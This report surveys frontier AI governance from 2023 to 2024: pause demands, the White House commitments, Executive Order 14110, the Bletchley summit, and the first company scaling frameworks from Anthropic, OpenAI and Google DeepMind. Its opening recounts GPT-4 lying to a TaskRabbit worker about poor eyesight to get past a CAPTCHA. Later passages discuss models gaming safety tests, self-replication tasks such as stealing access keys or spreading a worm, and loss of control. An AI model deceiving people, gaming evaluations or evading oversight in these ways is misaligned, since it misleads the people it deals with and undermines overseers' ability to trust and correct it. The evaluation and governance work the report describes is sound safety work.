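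Early tests were rough. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, looked for signs that the model could replicate on its own. In one test, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. The team concluded that the model could not yet replicate on its own, but it had tested only an early version. *ANCHOR* (2026) cites later research in which 11 of 32 systems were able to replicate themselves, although in scenarios that researchers had designed.

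Alignment is harder to test. A model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the shutdown. Shevlane and colleagues suggested honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, but as Bostrom had pointed out, good behaviour in a test may prove very little. They also worried that developers might train models to pass the tests, as Volkswagen had designed cars to pass emissions tests. Even accurate results could do harm if a competitor learned from them that it was falling behind, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model. Shevlane and colleagues considered evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

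In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed how governments should regulate frontier models. Several of the group had also worked on the evaluation paper. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly once somebody steals or publishes them. Ordinary product rules mostly deal with how people use a finished system, which they considered too late to address these problems. They therefore wanted expert bodies to write safety standards that would include risk assessments before release, outside scrutiny, and monitoring after release. Developers would have to register and report to regulators, who otherwise had little idea what companies were training. An authority would enforce the standards, perhaps by fining violators or by requiring a licence to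 release a model and possibly to train one.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote about "severe risks to public safety" and put little weight on extinction, which made their proposal acceptable to more people. The proposal is also much closer to the laws that followed than the pause letter or the *TIME* article is.

### What experts agreed on

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of expert support for such measures, conducted between 26 April and 8 May. The researchers invited 92 experts to rate 50 possible practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They received 51 replies, about half from AI companies and the rest mainly from universities, think tanks and nonprofits.

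| AI companies should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before releasing a model | 1.9 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if they find dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Register large training runs with a government | 1.1 |
| Notify a government before release | 0.9 |
| Avoid releasing models far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
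| Notify other AI companies before release | 0.4 |

On average, 85 percent of respondents agreed with each practice and under 5 percent disagreed. For the tests, risk assessments and audits, 98 percent agreed. Support was weaker for measures that involved telling a government or competitor what a company was doing. Company employees rated notifying a government 0.5 on average, while academics rated it 1.5. Company employees also rated pausing lower than other respondents did, at 1.4 against 1.9. Neither difference was statistically significant, given the small number of respondents.

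The consensus is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the experts, mostly from people already working on the safety of advanced AI, and kept the statements abstract. Almost anyone can support a pause after "dangerous" results if nobody has to say which results are dangerous, who decides or how long the pause lasts. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that the wording probably raised agreement, but saw it as a useful starting point. They hoped that companies would try out practices voluntarily, that the best would become standards, and that legislators would eventually turn those standards into law.

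### The case against

Some of the sharpest criticism of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter came from people it had cited in support. The letter's first reference is to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of ever larger language models. On 31 March, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, rejected the letter. They argued that talk of future "powerful digital minds" distracted people from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking data without permission, producing masses of synthetic text and images, and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label synthetic media.

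Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that society should deal with present harms and prepare for worse ones at the same time. The two agendas overlapped, since the Future of Life Institute's policy paper also covered liability, discrimination and the labelling of synthetic content. The senators asked mostly about elections, jobs, privacy and copyright rather than extinction, and Altman remarked near the end of the hearing that they had spent most of the day on current risks.

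But OpenAI's proposal gave the critics a good example. The company's founders thought existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies, and they wanted licences and audits only for much more powerful models. A company that argues this way can call for strict regulation while asking for very little regulation of anything it sells.

Others suspected that licences would protect the companies that already had them. Senator Josh Hawley told the witnesses that agencies usually "get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate". Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in July that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies and shut out open research. OpenAI replied that start-ups and open-source projects below the threshold would need no licence. Altman added that only a few companies could afford to train frontier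 models anyway.

That answer works only while training remains expensive. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller developers too, and if regulators keep raising it, they exempt models they once considered dangerous. Regulatory capture is harder to solve, because an agency would need expertise that is mostly found inside the companies. Not all the established companies wanted licensing. IBM's representative told the senators that no new agency was necessary and that the law should regulate particular uses of AI.

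Hawley preferred to let people sue the companies. Marcus objected that a lawsuit can take a decade. Liability is a poor remedy for extinction, since nobody would survive to claim or pay damages, but it can make companies more careful about smaller accidents with the same causes.

Few people in the Senate thought a pause could happen. Blumenthal warned that rivals abroad would keep going. Senator Cory Booker said that nobody could enforce a pause and that the companies were in a race. Altman opposed a pause of fixed length and preferred standards that a model must meet, although he expected OpenAI to find something it did not understand at some point and need to stop. Marcus, who had signed the letter to draw attention to the problem, admitted that a pause was unrealistic. He mainly wanted to stop companies releasing systems to a hundred million people without outside review.

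In spring 2023, outsiders would have had to rely largely on the companies' word that they had paused. The institute could argue that large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of scarce chips, and the United States had restricted exports of the best ones to China in October 2022. But the institute's own policy paper cites reports that Chinese groups were renting restricted chips through cloud services, and chips that would report unauthorised runs were only a research proposal. A short pause among the few leading American and British companies might still have been possible, because they were ahead and easy to identify, but a long one would have needed China's agreement and a verification system that nobody had yet built.

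### What the demands had achieved by the end of 2023

No company paused. Altman testified in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but in November he told the *Financial Times* that the company was working on it. Google trained Gemini during the months when the letter's signatories wanted a halt, and in December it announced that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute took credit for starting a global conversation about AI risk. This overstates the letter's role, since GPT-4 would have started one anyway, but the letter did make a halt to AI development a subject for legislators. No government took up Yudkowsky's call for a permanent halt. In 2025,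 a call for a ban on superintelligence drew far more signatures than the 2023 letter.

The law firm Pillsbury counted Senators Durbin, Graham, Welch and Booker among the supporters of a federal AI agency after the May hearing. In September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a law under which an independent body would license advanced models, but Congress did not pass such a law. Altman's emphasis had changed by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate and, Fortune (2025) reported, asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

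No international inspectorate existed by the end of the year either. UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke favourably of the idea in June and appointed an advisory body in October, but that body could only write reports. The extinction statement, which was meant only to draw attention, had a success in September when Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament.

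Governments and companies acted on some of the less dramatic requests. In October, President Biden ordered developers to report very large training runs and their safety test results to the government, which gave regulators some of the information that Anderljung and colleagues wanted them to have. Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models. Seven companies had promised the White House in July that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities before release, and by December Anthropic and OpenAI had written such tests into their policies. But no American or British official could yet stop a company from releasing a model that failed these tests.

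## The first pledges to governments, July to November 2023

In the summer of 2023, neither the American nor the British government had a law on frontier AI. Passing one would take years, but they could get promises from companies much sooner. Between July and November, the White House, the British government and the G7 produced documents asking AI companies to take precautions. Only one of these, an American executive order, created a legal duty, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

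### Eight promises to the White House

On 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), commits them to:

1. Red-team their models, which means having people inside and outside the company try to make a model do harm.
2. Work towards sharing information about risks and dangerous capabilities with governments and each other.
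3. Protect unreleased model weights against hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks.
6. Publish reports on the abilities, limits and test results of major new models.
7. Prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, and support education about AI.

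The commitments on red-teaming, information sharing and protecting model weights bear most directly on extreme risks. The companies agreed to give "significant attention" in their tests to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, control of physical equipment, and a model's ability to copy itself. Shevlane and colleagues had listed several of these dangers in May, along with deception and the ability to build other AI systems, which the White House left out. Self-replication is the closest the commitments come to addressing loss of control, and they never mention extinction. Public reports and rewards for finding flaws can help with any kind of risk. Watermarks, research on discrimination and AI for cancer detection have little to do with extreme risks.

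Where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They therefore exempted every model on the market in July 2023, as well as any later model that was no more powerful than those. Eight more companies, among them Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. A small developer's new model could therefore be covered even if it was much weaker than GPT-4.

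The most serious gap concerned what a company would do after a bad test result. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*, the companies did not commit to any particular response to the risks they found, or promise to hold back a model that crossed a "red line". A company could learn that its model helped novices make a pathogen and still release the model, or even publish its weights, without breaking any promise. Meta had published Llama 2's weights a few days before the announcement, and within a week somebody had posted a version with the safeguards removed.

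The commitments included several of the demands made in the spring, namely testing, the use of outside experts, safety research and the labelling of synthetic content. They left out the pause, licences, liability and control over computing power. The White House described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. The Center for AI Safety supported them partly as a precedent for legislation.

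### The companies form a club

The companies' promise to share information included setting up or joining a forum for common safety standards. Five days later, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, 2023). It would identify good safety practices, support research, build a public library of tests and help companies and governments exchange information about risks. To join, a company had to develop frontier models and show a "strong commitment" to safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

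Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, described the forum as possibly the first true AI lobby. It could be a lobby and still do useful technical work. The companies knew more than anyone else about testing frontier models, so regulators would probably borrow from the tests the companies published. Publishing tests also gave the companies a chance to shape the rules before legislators wrote any. The founders announced no penalty for a member that ignored the forum's advice.

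### A duty to report large training runs

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Much of the order deals with privacy, civil rights, jobs and the government's own use of AI. Its main provision on frontier models directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The definition includes models whose developers have added safeguards.

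The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws on a large scale, and evading human control through deception. The July commitments had omitted the last of these, which is a form of loss of control. Extinction is not among the examples.

Developers had to tell the government about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
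- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-teaming, including tests for help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, and what they had done to reduce the dangers.

Until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times the estimate for GPT-4. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model can be dangerous at a smaller size.

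Owners of large computing clusters had to report them too, with their location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second in one data centre with fast connections between its machines. A cluster of exactly that size could reach the reporting threshold for models in:

10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 12 days

Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical capacity. At 40 percent, the run would take 29 days. The cluster rule gave officials a list of places where somebody could train a reportable model within about a month. The order also required the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The Future of Life Institute had asked for similar checks in April, but for all customers.

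Biden could impose the reporting duty without Congress because the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defence. A general licensing system would have needed a new law. The reporting provision therefore gave officials no power to refuse permission for a training run or to block a release. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* noted that companies did not have to adopt adequate safety practices, but the government would see what they were doing. The duty came without the binding standards and enforcement that Anderljung and colleagues had wanted alongside it.

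Raul and Mushka wrote in *The US Plans to Lead the Way on Global AI Policy* that, after the order's first 90-day deadlines had passed, developers of the most powerful systems already had to report to the Department of Commerce. Because the reports went to the government, the public could not judge how complete they were.

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and actions he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He complained there about diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", but gave no reason specific to AI. Four weeks later, with the reporting duty gone, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates was well over the order's reporting threshold.

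Trump did not cancel the companies' voluntary commitments of 2023. They lasted longer than the binding executive order meant to build on them, because a president can end such an order with a signature. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the order did. Trump's administration later turned to voluntary pledges as well, in the White House accord of September 2026.

### Britain asks for plans to scale safely

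In September 2023, Britain's technology secretary asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. They did so on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day, the government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to what such policies might contain.

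The guide covers nine areas. Six of them correspond to commitments the companies had made at the White House in July. Two others, monitoring for misuse and checking training data for dangerous material, were additions. The most important new area was "responsible capability scaling", which is a plan for adding safeguards as models become more capable. A company would:

- assess the risks before developing a model and again before releasing it;
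- decide in advance how much risk is too much, in terms specific enough that different observers would agree on whether a model had reached the threshold;
- commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, and check afterwards how much risk remained;
- prepare to pause training or restrict access if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready.

This is an if-then commitment, and it revives the idea of a halt, which the White House had left out. The Future of Life Institute had wanted every laboratory to stop at once, whereas under the British scheme each company would stop separately, at a point it chose itself. To make a halt practical, the government suggested that companies warn customers in advance that they might lose access, and set a lower threshold as a buffer so that they would act before their models became dangerous.

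Some of the advice on testing was equally demanding. External evaluators should get enough time, permission to retrain a model, and a version without safeguards, since a thief or a determined user might remove them. Before training a model, developers should describe it to the authorities and explain why the training run posed no unacceptable risk. This resembled applying for the licence Altman had proposed in May, but no one had the power to refuse approval.

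The government's guide listed the main risks of frontier AI as misuse, loss of control and societal harms, without naming extinction. The government stressed that companies did not have to follow the guide and could best judge which practices applied to them. Six companies published policies in response. They disagreed on basic questions, including whether to release model weights openly. Meta argued that doing so improves safety, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind preferred to keep control of their models so that they could monitor use.

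### What governments agreed at Bletchley

In a speech on 26 October, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had been more direct about extinction than the guide. He quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement on it and warned that humanity could lose control of AI completely. He acknowledged that some experts thought this would never happen, but argued that leaders had to take even an unlikely risk seriously when the consequences were so grave.

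The agreement he obtained was milder. On 1 November, the first of the summit's two days, twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and mentioned "unintended issues of control", but not extinction. They encouraged frontier developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. They did not call for a pause, licences or an international inspectorate, and expected each country to choose its own approach.

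The declaration's weak wording helped to get China to sign alongside the United States. By signing, both governments at least acknowledged that frontier AI poses risks of this kind. China was not part of the more practical agreement on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and leading Western AI companies as supporting cooperation on tests.

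Most of the summit's practical results were efforts to learn more about AI. Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models, and the governments backed a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. They also agreed to meet again. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to publish safety frameworks.

Two days before the summit, the G7 countries had released a voluntary code, the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. It has eleven actions, many of them close to the July commitments in both wording and substance. Under the code, developers should test whether their models could help with weapons or hacking, or copy themselves. They should also protect model weights and publish test results. The G7 added models that train other models to the list of dangers,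 but did not mention extinction. The largest disaster the code describes is a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city", an entire field of activity or a community. Developers should not build or release systems that pose substantial risks to safety, but the G7 did not define "substantial" or provide for licences or a pause. It promised only to develop ways of monitoring whether companies followed the code.

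The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, published its *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023) on 30 October, the same day as Biden's order and the G7 code. The institute complained that AI was still the only powerful technology without meaningful binding safety standards. Biden's order did not meet the demand for such standards, because it required companies to report test results but not to pass the tests.

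### How well companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check on the White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. For example, a company earned the point for empowering its trust and safety team if it identified such a team and showed that the team had adequate resources or authority. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the full research team settled the rest.

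The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with four points (13 percent). The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. This does not prove that membership made them more careful, because these companies also publish more about frontier models, and the researchers awarded one of the points largely for membership.

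Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their results. The difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which scored zero out of three in one version and three in the other. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored two.

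Other measures against extreme risks also scored poorly. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every danger on the White House's list. They were also the only companies to get credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. In the detailed results, the ten indicators for red-teaming, information sharing and weight security average 39 percent, while the other twenty average 61 percent. Part of that gap comes from watermarking, where half the companies received full marks because they made no audio or image models. Without watermarking, the rest of the twenty average 53 percent.

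A company could score zero without breaking a promise. The companies had promised public reports on their models, but not public evidence that they had kept the other commitments. They have good reason to keep some security measures secret, since a detailed description could help a thief. The researchers also scored each company's flagship model even if it was no more powerful than the models of July 2023, so a company could lose points for omitting something the original text didn't require. Some companies developed hardly any models and had few weights to protect.

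A company can also earn a point for a precaution that doesn't work. It can have an access policy for its model weights and fail to enforce it, and outsiders reading its website would not know. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

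It is even harder to tell whether the pledge changed anything. Companies had commercial reasons to test their products and protect their model weights before July 2023, and nobody recorded what each was already doing. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges define what counts as fulfilment and require companies to report what they have changed, perhaps after six months. An outsider would still need access to a company's systems to confirm its report.

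## The first company frameworks and the dispute over them, September 2023 to May 2024

In autumn 2023, the British government asked AI companies for plans to scale safely, taking up an idea that a few researchers at ARC Evals had been urging on the companies for months. ARC Evals, which renamed itself METR in December, was the team that had tested whether GPT-4 could replicate on its own. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September and credited ARC Evals with the idea. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a general explanation, followed a week later.

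A responsible scaling policy is a safety framework that consists mainly of if-then commitments. "Scaling" means making models more capable, usually with more training compute. The developer states which dangerous abilities its current safeguards can handle, and at what point it would stop releasing or training models until the safeguards improve. METR also wanted each policy to explain how the company would test for those abilities, and how outsiders could check that it was keeping its commitments.

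### Why not stop at once?

METR credits much of the idea to Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, and thanks Holden Karnofsky, of the funder Open Philanthropy, for help in presenting it. Both men feared that humans might lose control of AI, and thought an immediate worldwide pause would be safer than anything companies would do voluntarily. In *We're not ready*, Karnofsky (2023) wanted such a pause to cover chip production and research on better algorithms as well as larger models, and to end only when developers could go further with negligible risk of catastrophe.

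Neither man expected governments to agree to this, and both were unsure about weaker measures. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, warned that a pause on large training runs in the West alone might backfire. Development could move to countries with laxer rules, and chip factories would keep running. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, developers coming out of a two-year pause could immediately use four times as much compute, so AI abilities might jump when people were least used to them. One reader replied that demand from AI companies funds chip production, so a halt to training would slow it too. That seems right for a long pause, but a short one would probably not change many chip orders.

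Christiano thought the risk from current models was low enough that a company could defend continuing if it had a good plan for noticing and reacting to danger. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, went further in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should ask companies to adopt that condition. He also argued that companies will accept strict limits on models they have not built yet, because they give up future revenue more readily than present revenue.

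The proposal meets this report's test for an extinction motive. METR wrote that a company might have to commit to an indefinite pause if AI could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so quickly lead to AI that could.

### A biological weapon, from threat to decision

A policy of this kind starts from a threat model, an account of who might do harm, by what steps, and what stops them now. In METR's biological example, some trained biologists could already build a dangerous weapon, but most would-be terrorists lack the expertise. A language model might supply that expertise by walking them through laboratory procedures in detail.

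The company then has to decide how much help from a model is too much. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) set the threshold at the point where access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. To test whether a model crosses the threshold, the company can train a version that does not refuse requests, since a thief could remove the refusals cheaply. It can then compare people who have this version with similar people who do not.

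Suppose a company asks 200 biology students to write instructions for producing a pathogen. Half have only a search engine, and the other half also have the model being tested. The company decides that a rise of 20 percentage points in the success rate would be dangerous, and sets its alarm at 10 points to be safe. Ten of the 100 students without the model succeed, compared with 22 of the 100 who have it. The 12-point difference triggers the alarm.

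With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 points, so the model may be nearly useless to a terrorist or already over the limit. The margin between 10 and 20 also has to cover abilities that the testers failed to bring out. Millions of users will try tricks that a small team never thought of, and the model may improve with further training before the next test.

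METR's example calls for two safeguards at this point. The company must be able to stop users, including its own staff, from getting help with weapons, and to stop anyone from stealing the weights. If it has good security but unreliable monitoring, it may keep the model but not use it, even internally. If its security is weak, it must protect the weights as well as it can and stop developing such models until security improves. If both safeguards work, it can release the model and let medical researchers benefit from the same knowledge of biology.

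Anthropic set out the decision in more detail. If its security measures for the next level were ready, it would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise it would pause and investigate whether the test had been too sensitive. If it had, Anthropic could write a new test, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the dangerous level, training would wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

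### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) rise with the danger a model poses. A chess program is ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse or shows early signs of being able to replicate by itself. Before training such a model, Anthropic had to make its weights hard for criminals and terrorists to steal, and expensive for states. Anthropic could release the model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it, probably spending dozens of hours on each subject.

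Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model. It guessed that an ASL-4 model might be able to survive and copy itself indefinitely in the real world unless people made a focused effort to stop it. One participant in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a published conversation between researchers, called the policy "an RSP IOU on the most important questions".

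The policy is most precise about testing. Anthropic promised tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better training methods as well as raw computation. A method that achieves the same result with half the computation doubles a developer's effective compute. The tests were meant to give warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

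If a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, Anthropic's tests should give a warning from 100 units. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model at 99 units and gets no warning. The next test comes after a fourfold increase in compute, at 396 units, and gives the warning while the model is still about a third below the danger point. But nobody knows the danger point beforehand. To set the warning at a sixth of that level, a company has to predict how a dangerous ability will grow with compute, and Anthropic said only that it had "aimed" for a buffer of this size.

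Anthropic gave five sample tasks for autonomous replication, each of which would take a human expert two to eight hours. One required the model to build a fake copy of Anthropic's service that stole customers' access keys, and another required it to write a worm that spread a language model agent across poorly protected computers. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, at a cost of up to about $1,000 a try. Passing half the tasks would trigger the alarm.

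Ten tries are a generous allowance, but not as generous as they sound. If a model has a 10 percent chance on each independent try, its chance of passing a task is:

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 percent

Passing half of the five tasks means passing at least three. A model with that 10 percent chance on every task would pass three or more about 77 percent of the time, so the test would miss it nearly one time in four. More tasks would make the result more reliable. Anthropic called these five placeholders.

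Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to. The one large exception was that it might loosen the restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, if a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

### OpenAI's two limits

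OpenAI published the beta version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy. It rated each model twice, with and without safeguards.

OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated medium or below in every category after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it was rated high or below. For example, a model that could help a student with an introductory biology course make a known weapon would be a high risk. OpenAI could keep training it, but could release it only if refusals and monitoring brought the risk down to medium. Refusals would not stop someone who stole a model from misusing it, so OpenAI also promised stronger security for any model rated high before safeguards.

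Release and training therefore had different limits. This makes sense for misuse, since a model that can help make weapons does little harm if nobody outside the company can use it, but it makes less sense for loss of control. In the autonomy category, a critical model was one that could escape OpenAI's security, survive on its own, or do AI research without people. OpenAI required "dependable evidence" that such a model would not start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to. Nobody knew how to produce that evidence in 2023, so taken literally, the requirement would have stopped development once a model reached the critical level.

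OpenAI's biological threshold was high. A model that gave meaningful help to existing weapons experts was only a medium risk, so OpenAI could release it without special safeguards. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the structure but expressed hope that the final version would have lower thresholds. OpenAI promised to test models at every doubling of effective compute, more often than Anthropic, but stated no buffer. It relied instead on forecasts, with safeguards due as soon as it expected a model to reach a threshold.

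The chief executive could make decisions without the Safety Advisory Group, and the board could reverse them. In December 2023 there was reason to doubt that the board could use this power. A month earlier it had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors were gone.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

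Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced Google DeepMind's version in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024. The *Frontier Safety Framework* defines seven "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way. In biology, one level is the ability to significantly help an amateur develop a known threat, and another is the ability to help an expert develop a new one. In AI research, the levels range from tripling the pace of algorithmic progress to automating the whole research process cheaply.

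Google DeepMind planned tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, with a sixfold buffer between each alarm and the critical level. In the earlier example, a model tested at 99 units would next be tested at 594, 1 percent below the danger point. Anthropic's fourfold intervals and sixfold buffer leave much more room for error.

Google DeepMind described five levels of security and four levels of safeguards for release, but had not yet matched them to the seven critical abilities. The framework therefore did not commit the company to definite responses. If a model set off an alarm before the safeguards were ready, the company would halt its release or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. The framework also put off addressing the risk of AI systems acting against people. Its autonomy level covered people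 misusing an independent model, so loss of control, the danger that most worried the inventors of such frameworks, was largely missing. The document doesn't mention extinction. One critic titled a post on the Effective Altruism Forum *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
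| Tests due after | 4 times the effective compute, or 3 months | 2 times the effective compute, or a major new method | 6 times the effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning (an aim) |
| Buffer before the dangerous level | 6 times (an aim) | None stated | 6 times, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Release stops if | Safeguards for the model's level are not ready | Risk with safeguards is above medium | Suitable safeguards are not ready |
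| Training stops if | Security for the next level is not ready | Risk with safeguards is critical | Security is not ready, unless more precise tests clear the model |
| Loss of control | Tests for replication; more promised at ASL-4 | Tests for autonomy; evidence of alignment at critical | Left for later versions |
| Who has the last word | The board, on changes to the policy | The chief executive, unless the board overrules | Not stated |

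### Whether optimists and pessimists could agree

The main public argument over these policies took place in October 2023, in the weeks before the Bletchley summit. METR's case for them was that people can agree on a rule without agreeing on the risk. One person might see a 5 percent chance that the next generation of models will be able to help build a pandemic virus, and another a 90 percent chance. Both can accept that the company should stop if tests find this ability, even though the first expects to meet the rule without slowing development and the second expects it to halt development soon.

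This works only if the tests are good, as METR acknowledged. Hubinger argued that they could be trusted for a while. He thought testers could measure fairly reliably what a model could do if it tried, provided that they also trained it to do its best, but nobody yet knew how to test reliably what it would choose to do. Its intentions would matter less while it was too weak to take over even if it tried. Once models were strong enough to do so, he argued, developers must either understand a model's inner workings well enough to show that it is safe, or stop.

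Critics doubted that anyone would notice the change in time. In the comments on *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, which reproduces METR's original text, one reader pointed out that the promises depended only on the risks that companies noticed. Another feared that developers would adjust their models until the models seemed safe, and keep scaling them until a takeover was easy. Christiano put the probability that Anthropic's threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90 percent. In the discussion of his post, he argued that a good standard need only flag more than 90 percent of unsafe systems. But if five such systems each had an independent 90 percent chance of being caught, the chance of catching all five would be only 59 percent.

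Supporters of a moratorium had good reason to reject a conditional halt, which lets development continue until somebody finds evidence of danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute wanted development to stop until somebody had evidence of safety. METR first called its proposal a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. It later replaced that phrase with the more modest claim that the policies were "intended to appeal to both".

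### How much risk is acceptable

Christiano thought that very good policies, carried out well, might cut the risk of catastrophe by a factor of ten. He had international regulation in mind, so the estimate does not apply to voluntary policies. One commenter thought the risk would more likely fall by a factor of about 1.25. If the risk started at 10 percent, it would fall to 1 percent under Christiano's estimate and 8 percent under the commenter's.

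They disagreed mostly about how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. Christiano expected that if fear of catastrophe halted a ten-trillion-dollar industry for years, people might put a thousand times more effort into safety than they otherwise would. The commenter thought the problem might be so hard that even that much effort would make only a modest difference, and that some countries would probably leave the agreement before anyone solved it.

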